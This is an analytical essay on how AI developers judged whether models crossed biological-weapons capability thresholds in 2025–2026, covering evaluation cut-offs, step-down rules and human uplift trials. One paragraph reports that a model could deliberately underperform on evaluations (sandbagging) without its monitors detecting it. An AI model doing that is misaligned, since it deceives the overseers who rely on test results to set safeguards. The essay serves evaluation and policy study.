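Anthropic came closest to a medical non-inferiority trial when it tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift was 2.53 times, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That caution was statistically reasonable, because each group had only eight to ten people and chance could easily have moved the figure past 2.8. But nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its cut-off. A non-inferiority trial would have built the caution into the rule by requiring the whole confidence interval to fall below 2.8, and it would have recruited enough people to make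 that possible.

Several groups have asked for thresholds that outsiders can check. The British government's guidance recommends defining them so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. Pistillo cites this guidance in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025) to argue that existing thresholds are too loosely defined to verify. He proposes that standards bodies list the precursory capabilities, the component abilities that come before a dangerous one, that every developer should measure.

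*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 166 experts to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. The participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to assess. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold. Precautionary activation complicates such disclosure, because a developer can announce its safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, without determining whether the model has exceeded the threshold.

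Pre-registration in the medical sense would require a developer to file the margin, the test and the sample size with an outside body before testing the model.

### Models that the tests still cleared

Defenders can answer the charge of unfalsifiability by pointing out that Anthropic's procedure can clear a model, since Anthropic used it to do so twice in May 2025. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it ruled out the next level, ASL-4, whose weapons threshold concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. It also ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

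The reply is sound, but Anthropic also relied on judgement. For two long virology tasks, it had set two cut-offs. A score under 50 per cent ruled ASL-3 out, a score over 80 per cent ruled it in, and anything between required more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle on both tasks, and Anthropic ruled ASL-3 out because of other evidence, including expert red-teamers who found the model much like its predecessor. Opus 4 scored above the upper cut-off on one of the tasks, yet Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Two-sided cut-offs are a good design because a result can count against either conclusion, but here they were only one input to an overall assessment.

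Some of Anthropic's evidence for ruling out ASL-4 came from comparing Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. One set of questions, on the creative engineering of harmless organisms, had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic counted a score close to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety. It recognised that such comparisons have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that a threshold has been crossed, and did not treat the result as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4. If each model could be 5 per cent better than the last without causing alarm, the ability would double in 15 steps.

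As models improve, the reply depends on testers building harder tests fast enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company had already retired two cybersecurity tests for the High level and was considering retiring biology tests for that level that it thought were at or near saturation. For Critical, the level above High, OpenAI introduced three biology tests that use unpublished laboratory data, so that a model cannot simply recall the answers. Astra scored below the cut-off on all three. For example, it scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60 when predicting how mutations would change a protein's function.

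The tests could therefore still provide evidence that a model had not reached the next level, though they could largely no longer do so for the level below. OpenAI had set the new cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it described them as preliminary and expected to change them as it learned more. Revising a crude cut-off is reasonable, but if OpenAI raised the cut-off to 0.70 and a later model then scored 0.65, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had raised it because the science had improved or because the change was convenient. OpenAI could avoid that suspicion by also scoring each new model against the old cut-off.

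### A threshold that is hard to measure

A better test cannot help if nobody can say what result would meet the definition. OpenAI requires the risks it tracks to be "measurable", meaning it can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. Its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement fits this requirement poorly. A model reaches the threshold if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a generational improvement, like the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

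The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this threshold "hardly falsifiable". OpenAI gives no test for a superhuman research scientist, no definition of a generational improvement, no way to decide whether two improvements are equivalent, and no number of months. The underlying trends are also hard to measure. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

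The essay suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement uncertainty. The uncertainty interval spans only a factor of three, so on its own it would not hide a fivefold change. But OpenAI would have to compare two uncertain rates, one for 2024 and one for the later period. If both were that uncertain, a true fivefold acceleration could in the worst case be measured as less than twofold.

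The threshold may also take effect too late. OpenAI would not have to halt until progress had continued at five times the 2024 pace for half a year. That amounts to two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace, which the essay rounds to about three. This objection is separate from the one about measurement, since a perfectly measurable threshold can still be too high.

The essay's replacement definition uses the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Development would halt once the time horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference, and an independent body would decide when that had happened. Two observers could agree on whether a model had met this definition, which is a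 clear improvement. The essay concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. Testers would also need tasks that take people two months, which are slow and expensive to prepare. The time horizon might also be the wrong thing to measure, because a model could do well on self-contained tasks without speeding up research much.

A definition can contain vague words and still be usable. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, 25 days later, it had enough evidence to decide that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had turned previously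 unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

It could do so because an exploit either works or does not, and researchers can run one safely on their own machines. They cannot check a plan for a pandemic that way. The case was also easier because it showed that a model had an ability, which takes only one success. A month of failed attacks would have left open whether a better prompt or another week would have produced one. When a developer "cannot rule out" an ability, later tests can therefore confirm it more easily than exclude it, and a developer that wants to be able to withdraw safeguards must decide beforehand how many failures are enough.

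### What a step-down rule would contain

Precautionary activation can't be falsified, because a policy is neither true nor false, but critics can still object that no outcome has to count against it. The developer can credit the safeguards if no attack occurs, and conclude that it needed stronger ones if an attack does. A step-down rule would attach a definite consequence to at least one outcome.

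Such a rule would name a test that many harmless models still fail, and state the margin, the number of participants or attempts, and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities. For example, a developer might promise to withdraw its filters if the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift was below 1.5 times in a laboratory trial with several hundred novices, and if outside experts given a fixed period with an unfiltered model could not overturn the result. These figures are illustrative. The developer should choose them so that a model that meets them is too unlikely to be dangerous for the safeguards' benefits to outweigh their drawbacks.

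The rule would also need a deadline, because otherwise a developer could keep evaluating indefinitely. If the deadline passed without an answer, the developer could keep the safeguards and accept every other obligation that applies to a model above the threshold, which would remove an advantage of leaving the question open. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic itself argued its earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

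The developer should require stronger evidence to relax its protections against theft than to remove filters, because it can restore a filter but cannot recover stolen weights.

A serious difficulty for any step-down rule is that a model might deliberately fail a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial experiments where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected, though OpenAI did not report that it had sandbagged the biology tests. If dangerous models could fail at will, a failure would be much weaker evidence of safety, as in the example where 40 per cent of them failed. Under its framework, OpenAI would use testing methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. A step-down rule would have to include one of these measures.

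Anthropic left itself free to withdraw the ASL-3 protections, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have withdrawn a precautionary activation since. Williams and Freund found that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 kept its ASL-3 protections in place and committed the company to at least that level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

The lack of withdrawals is weak evidence for the critics. It could mean that developers never intended to look for reasons to withdraw, but also that the first models were dangerous or that their successors soon became so. Developers also have little reason to finish a long trial on an old model, because a result that cleared last year's model would not clear its replacement, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever. How often developers clear new models is more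 informative. Anthropic cleared one of the two models it released in May 2025. If a developer released many models of varying ability without clearing any, its tests would no longer be affecting the decision.

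## Developers' own tests at the time they acted

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published biology test results for the models on which they activated safeguards in 2025. Their tests drew on much the same material, including some of the same questions. Anthropic set cut-offs for most of its tests, OpenAI published no cut-offs, and Google DeepMind set an alert level below its capability threshold.

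### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran ten biology evaluations on Claude Opus 4, seven of them for the ASL-3 threshold. Of those seven, one was a small trial with human participants, one was red-teaming by specialists, and five tested the model on its own. Where it could, Anthropic tested a version without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide the model's capabilities.

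| Test | Opus 4 | Comparison | Cut-off | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks: design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus | 0.83 and 0.72 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0.55 and 0.635 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.80 rules it in | More concern |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT): troubleshoot laboratory problems from text and images, picking every correct statement | Above Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Expert virologists: 22.1% | 22.1% | Saturated, since Sonnet 3.7 already passed |
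| Bioweapons knowledge: 33 written questions | Beat experts on 17 | Sonnet 3.7: 18 | 27 | Well below, but the grading is unreliable |
| DNA screening: design fragments that assemble into a pathogen and get past suppliers' checks | Never managed both | No model managed both | Both, for at least one of ten pathogens | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench: multiple-choice questions on protocols, sequences, cloning and figures | Human level on three of four parts | Sonnet 4: close to human level on three | Human level on all four | Not reached |

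The virology tasks gave the strongest sign of danger, because one score was in the range Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. Most of the improvement over earlier models came from designing sequences, which is done on a computer, rather than from writing laboratory protocols.

Anthropic also counted the best of five attempts at the first task, though an attacker who could not tell which attempt was right would do worse. For its ASL-4 creative-engineering questions, Anthropic instead used the average score because an attacker could not check the answers. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on these questions but reached 0.81 if the best of 30 answers to each one counted. Anthropic's scoring therefore leaned towards caution at ASL-3 and made ASL-4 easier to rule out.

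Opus 4 did not reach the cut-off on three of the five tests. If these were sound rule-out tests, any one of the three results should have cleared the model. Anthropic did not clear it, and that was reasonable, because none of the three measures something an attacker clearly needs. The part of LAB-Bench that Opus 4 failed tested whether it could read scientific figures. The grading of the knowledge questions was too variable to rely on, and their cut-off was oddly high, since Anthropic would have been concerned only if the model beat experts on 27 of the 33. A model that beats experts on 17 is roughly as good as an expert, which might be enough to help a novice.

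Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. Anthropic asked them for a report, rather than a score, on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that the model substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a biological weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In its activation report, Anthropic cited these sessions, along with the virus tasks and better use of tools, to explain why it treated Opus 4 differently from Sonnet 4.

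### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI compared ChatGPT Agent with its earlier models and with scientists with doctorates. The first four tests below were its own, and the security research group SecureBio ran the fifth.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing: also above 20% |
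| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models | Average human: 40% |
| 108 open-ended questions on repairing a faulty laboratory protocol | Best of OpenAI's models, but below 42% | Median expert: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up only in the field | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% |
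| Ten questions from World-Class Biology, a very hard test that SecureBio built | 4 correct | o3: 1.5 correct on average |

OpenAI concluded from the first test that models with web access could assemble information on every stage. It did not say what score on any of the tests would have counted as High or as safe. On OpenAI's own four tests, the agent performed almost the same as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High three months earlier. OpenAI responded to this similarity by pointing to the trend across its models.

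SecureBio's work gave OpenAI a more specific reason. Eight of its staff found the agent about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that require finding and combining many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The World-Class Biology result supports them only weakly. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15 per cent chance of getting each question right, it would still have got four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any new model compared with o3. But it picked 15 hard VCT questions in a similar way and the agent failed those, so the selection alone does not guarantee a gain.

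Two other SecureBio tests went wrong because the agent apparently changed during the testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, instead of after a long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below o3. Those scores are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked properly.

Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found it better than earlier models at citing obscure publications and able to handle several parts of a project in one request. In a separate exercise, seven experts used an unrestricted version for three to five hours each and rated its success at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale.

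The seven experts thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience. Someone with only undergraduate biology would still need practical skill and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so it does not cover the people the experts were most confident the agent would help. But the experts added that the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist.

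### An alert level below the threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that flags when a model may be approaching a critical capability level, the company's term for a capability threshold. The company can respond to an alert without first deciding whether the model has reached that level.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini that tests several hypotheses in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches the level itself if it can give an actor with few resources significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Google DeepMind wrote that it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached this level, that it needed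 more study to decide, and that it had added filters and monitoring as a precaution.

The company used three kinds of evidence:

- On multiple-choice tests, including an easier version of VCT, Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model. Google DeepMind regards the knowledge in these tests as necessary for causing severe harm but not sufficient.
- On open-ended questions, specialists found the answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before, but the model did not consistently get a user through all the difficult steps.
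- Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios. They estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time it would save, and found substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

Google DeepMind said the main reason for the alert was the experts' assessment, combined with the model's general capabilities. The multiple-choice scores therefore mattered less than a survey of 15 people, whose estimates the company did not publish. The company also did not say what result triggers an alert, so outsiders can't tell whether another company's model would have triggered one.

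The design has a clear advantage, though, because an alert can still end in a finding that a model is below the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the cybersecurity alert, and Deep Think reached it too, but Google DeepMind still concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level. It could point to hard tasks that the model failed, such as 10 of 13 in one set of hacking challenges and 8 of 12 in another. In biology the company had no comparable set of hard, realistic tasks, and the question stayed open.

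### What outside reviewers found

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the three companies' reports shortly after the release of Opus 4. His main complaint was that the companies did not explain why strong results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, but did not say why it thought o3 was below High. Google DeepMind gave six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

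When ChatGPT Agent came out in July, Stein-Perlman pointed out that its scores closely resembled o3's. If the scores were too high to clear the agent, they had probably been too high to clear o3. OpenAI has a partial defence, because it later lowered one of the o3 scores. On the open-ended protocol questions, o3 had scored 43 per cent, just above the median expert, but it fell below the median expert after OpenAI did more to stop models from finding the answers online.

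Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies often failed to draw out what their models could do. His clearest examples come from tests of AI research rather than biology. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of research tasks, although the evaluation group METR had got 0.51 from an older Claude model. A Google DeepMind score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. If the biology tests had similar faults, the models were more capable than the reports suggested, which would weaken the companies' claims of safety and strengthen the case for precaution.

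The format of a test can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows this with VCT. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio recommends a much harder version that asks for every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI also used multiple-choice questions from SecureBio for ChatGPT Agent, so the lack of improvement there may partly reflect the format.

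Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three developers had helped to write. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Reed and colleagues then added the missing human scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind had concluded that the model was below the critical level.

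Ho and Berg paid more attention to what the questions measured. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Some of the questions were poor stand-ins for weapons work. In the protocol part of LAB-Bench, for example, the model must find an error that the test's designers inserted into a public protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

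Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably wrong to call VCT saturated, because the best score at the time, o3's 43.8 per cent, left plenty of room for improvement. The disagreement is partly about the cut-off. With the pass mark at the experts' 22.1 per cent, the test could no longer separate Opus 4 from models that Anthropic had already cleared. A higher pass mark would have made the test useful again, but Anthropic would have had to explain why a model that outperforms expert virologists at troubleshooting is still safe.

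Ho and Berg gave Anthropic credit for publishing any cut-offs for individual tests, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. They noted that companies rarely run each other's private tests. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done on Anthropic's evaluations. At least some of the difference between the companies' decisions may therefore come from their tests rather than their models.

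### From written answers to laboratory work

All of these tests measure performance on a computer. A good score shows that a model knows relevant facts, can plan a long project and can suggest what went wrong in an experiment someone describes. This is evidence about part of the risk, because a beginner who gets stuck needs such advice.

None of the tests shows whether a beginner could use the advice. Ho and Berg distinguish somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people learn by doing, from other practical knowledge that can be written down. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model recognises contamination in a cell culture, but not whether a novice would notice it in the dish or could avoid it next time. The tests also mostly leave out how hard it is to get a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

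Anthropic reported that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some thought its role as a barrier was overstated. Ho and Berg also suspected that sceptics put too much weight on physical skill, since virologists do not treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles. Anthropic said it did not know how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world, and it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Readers who know every test score could therefore still disagree about the probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, with one putting it at 10 per cent and another at 60 per cent.

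### Whether the results support "cannot rule out"

The tests supported activating the safeguards for Opus 4. One score fell in the range meant to rule ASL-3 in, and specialists reported substantially higher risk in parts of the process. Given these results, it is hard to defend a probability of danger below 6.25 per cent, the base-case threshold for activation. Opus 4 fell short on three tests, but those tests were too weak to outweigh this evidence. The results do not show that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, since the specialists also found errors that would have defeated many attackers.

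The case for Deep Think is probably similar, but outsiders can check less of it because the decisive evidence was the experts' unpublished estimates.

ChatGPT Agent's scores also support precaution, but almost equally for o3. The agent's better research skills are a reason to rate it somewhat higher, and any threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike. But OpenAI had published nothing that explained why it drew the line between these two. Leaving o3 below High in April was the weaker of its two decisions, and critics are wrong to cite the similar scores as a sign of needless caution in July. The same applies, less strongly, to Sonnet 4, which beat the expert score on VCT.

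Some better tests were available. Anthropic used the harder version of VCT in May 2025, so OpenAI could have reported a full result on it in July. OpenAI instead relied on a multiple-choice test on which even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average. The companies could also have exchanged their private tests.

None of this would have shown whether novices could succeed in a laboratory. That requires a laboratory trial. Anthropic had funded longer-term studies of laboratory skills, but they were not finished when it released Opus 4. Ho and Berg suggested that developers run such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running one for every new model might be too expensive.

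### The same tests in 2026

Models have since improved on most of these tests. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives that model's VCT score as 57.4 per cent, up from 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and compared with an expert average of 22.1 per cent. The rise from o3's 43.8 per cent supports Ho and Berg's view that models could still score higher on the test in 2025. On the long virology tasks, where Opus 4 had scored 0.83 and 0.72, the models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 0.79 and 1.00, so the cut-off of 0.80 no longer separates them well.

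The DNA screening task is one of the few from 2025 that a strong model can still fail. Mythos Preview could design sequences that assemble or sequences that evade screening, but could not reliably do both. Opus 4 had a similar result a year earlier. However, failing the task would clear a model only if attackers had no other way to get a pathogen.

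## Controlled trials with human participants

Uplift trials measure whether people can act on a model's advice, which the automated tests do not. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, and give both groups the same task, time and other resources. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the model. They usually state the uplift as a ratio. If 10 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone and 20 per cent with the internet and a model, the uplift is twofold.

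In some trials, participants only write a plan, which experts grade. In others, they work in a wet lab, handling cells and liquids. Planning trials take days and wet-lab trials take months, so developers had only planning results when they activated their safeguards.

### Plans on paper

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. This was the planning trial of Claude Opus 4 that produced the 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic hired outside participants and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

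Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42 per cent and the group with Opus 4 63 per cent. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 times, slightly above the 1.53 times for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic's upper cut-off for this trial was an uplift of 5 times. The control group averaged 25 per cent, and nobody can score more than 100 per cent, so the uplift could be at most 4 times. The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but its result could not have reached the upper cut-off.

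A slightly lower average score in the control group would have raised the uplift above the lower cut-off of 2.8 times. If that group had averaged 22 per cent, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of 2.86 times. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have been enough to reduce the average to that level.

Every participant also made at least one critical error. A score of 63 per cent is therefore very different from a 63 per cent chance of success, and the ratio of two scores does not show how much more likely an attack becomes. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are much weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

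OpenAI reported no controlled human trial for ChatGPT Agent. Seven experts rated how much they thought the model would help people at various levels of expertise, but nobody attempted the same work without it. OpenAI had run a controlled planning trial with GPT-4 in 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The gains in both groups were small and not statistically significant.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

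By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a member of the main wet-lab trial's team writing for METR (2026). It was unclear whether a novice could use such a model's advice to do laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Earlier hands-on trials had involved ten people or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results of the Active Site trial the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

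Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with their filters turned off. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using AI models.

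Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols or technical instruction, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes:

- measuring liquids accurately with a pipette
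- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling two specified loops of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a harmless virus in cells
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample.

The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three middle tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders, and employees of several AI developers helped with the study design, but the funders had no authority over it.

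| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models | Uplift (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
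| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, and none of these results qualifies. Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed the core tasks.

Some secondary results favoured the models. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others (P = 0.025). The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this result alone is weak evidence. In the full sample, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

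Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, reports 16 out of 17. Either count suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress, even if they rarely helped them finish. But the steps are not independent evidence, because someone who gets further in a task counts as a success at each step along the way.

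The models' mistakes explain some of the disappointing results. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants also varied in how they used the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and over the eight weeks participants with access to them became less convinced that the models were helping.

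### Why a null result is compatible with moderate uplift

A statistically non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. Active Site had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were around 6 per cent, so the main comparison depended on the nine people who completed the tasks.

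Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore probably have missed a doubling. The confidence interval is also wide, running from 0.24, which would mean the models prevented three-quarters of successes, to 2.62, which would mean they produced more than two and a half times as many.

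The main outcome depended on the few participants who completed all three core tasks. To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including those that many people completed, in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the AI models helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32 times, although the observed ratio was below 1.

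The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one they had registered in advance. It also relies on the tasks being similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. The trial therefore suggests that mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory, but it does not rule out that they gave none.

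Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, above the expert average. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The rise from 5 to 17 per cent is about 3.4 times when expressed as a ratio of percentages, as the laboratory results are.

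That is still a far larger gain than Active Site found. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. If so, a developer that extrapolated from written answers in 2025 would have overestimated how much its model could help a novice in the laboratory.

### What critics and defenders can conclude

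Critics can say that Anthropic introduced safeguards against an effect that the best trial did not clearly find, even though participants used Opus 4 itself and its main rivals with the filters turned off. Critics can also point out that the whole confidence interval for the core tasks is below Anthropic's own lower cut-off of 2.8 times. The models would therefore have passed a non-inferiority trial with that margin.

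But the 2.8 cut-off applied to total uplift, and the trial covered only part of the process. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the steps work together. Anthropic's planning trial had covered more of the process and found a larger advantage, so total uplift could exceed 2.8 times even if laboratory uplift did not. Active Site's participants were also volunteers with limited time and little practice at getting good answers from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

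The trial also doesn't show that hands-on skill will remain a reliable barrier. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Far more people failed at cloning, but the models' errors there were about information, and better models could correct them. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on hands-on skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, though making an explosive is a different task from making a virus.

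The trial gives critics a good reason to lower their estimate of the danger from mid-2025 models. It now seems unlikely that Opus 4 would make novices several times more successful in a laboratory. But Anthropic did not have this result in May 2025, and an uplift of 1.4 times could still matter if enough people attempted an attack.

### Results that arrive too late

Newer models came out before the trial ended. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, but most of the work was already over. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that waited for the results before deciding about Opus 4 would have waited nine months and replaced the model in the meantime.

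The delay makes trials better at confirming a precautionary activation than at ending one. A finding of large uplift probably also applies to the developer's later, stronger models, but if a trial finds little uplift, a stronger model may still cross the threshold. A developer could partly solve this by extending the tested model's clearance to any new model that scores no higher on a set of hard automated tests, but new models are usually built to score higher.

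Later human studies have mostly returned to assessing written plans, often with experts as participants. In a virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates who were planning a virus reconstruction did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone. In another trial, in April 2026, experts scored an average of 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, though none of their plans was fully viable. These results matter more for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns help to capable groups, than for the novice threshold behind the 2025 activations.

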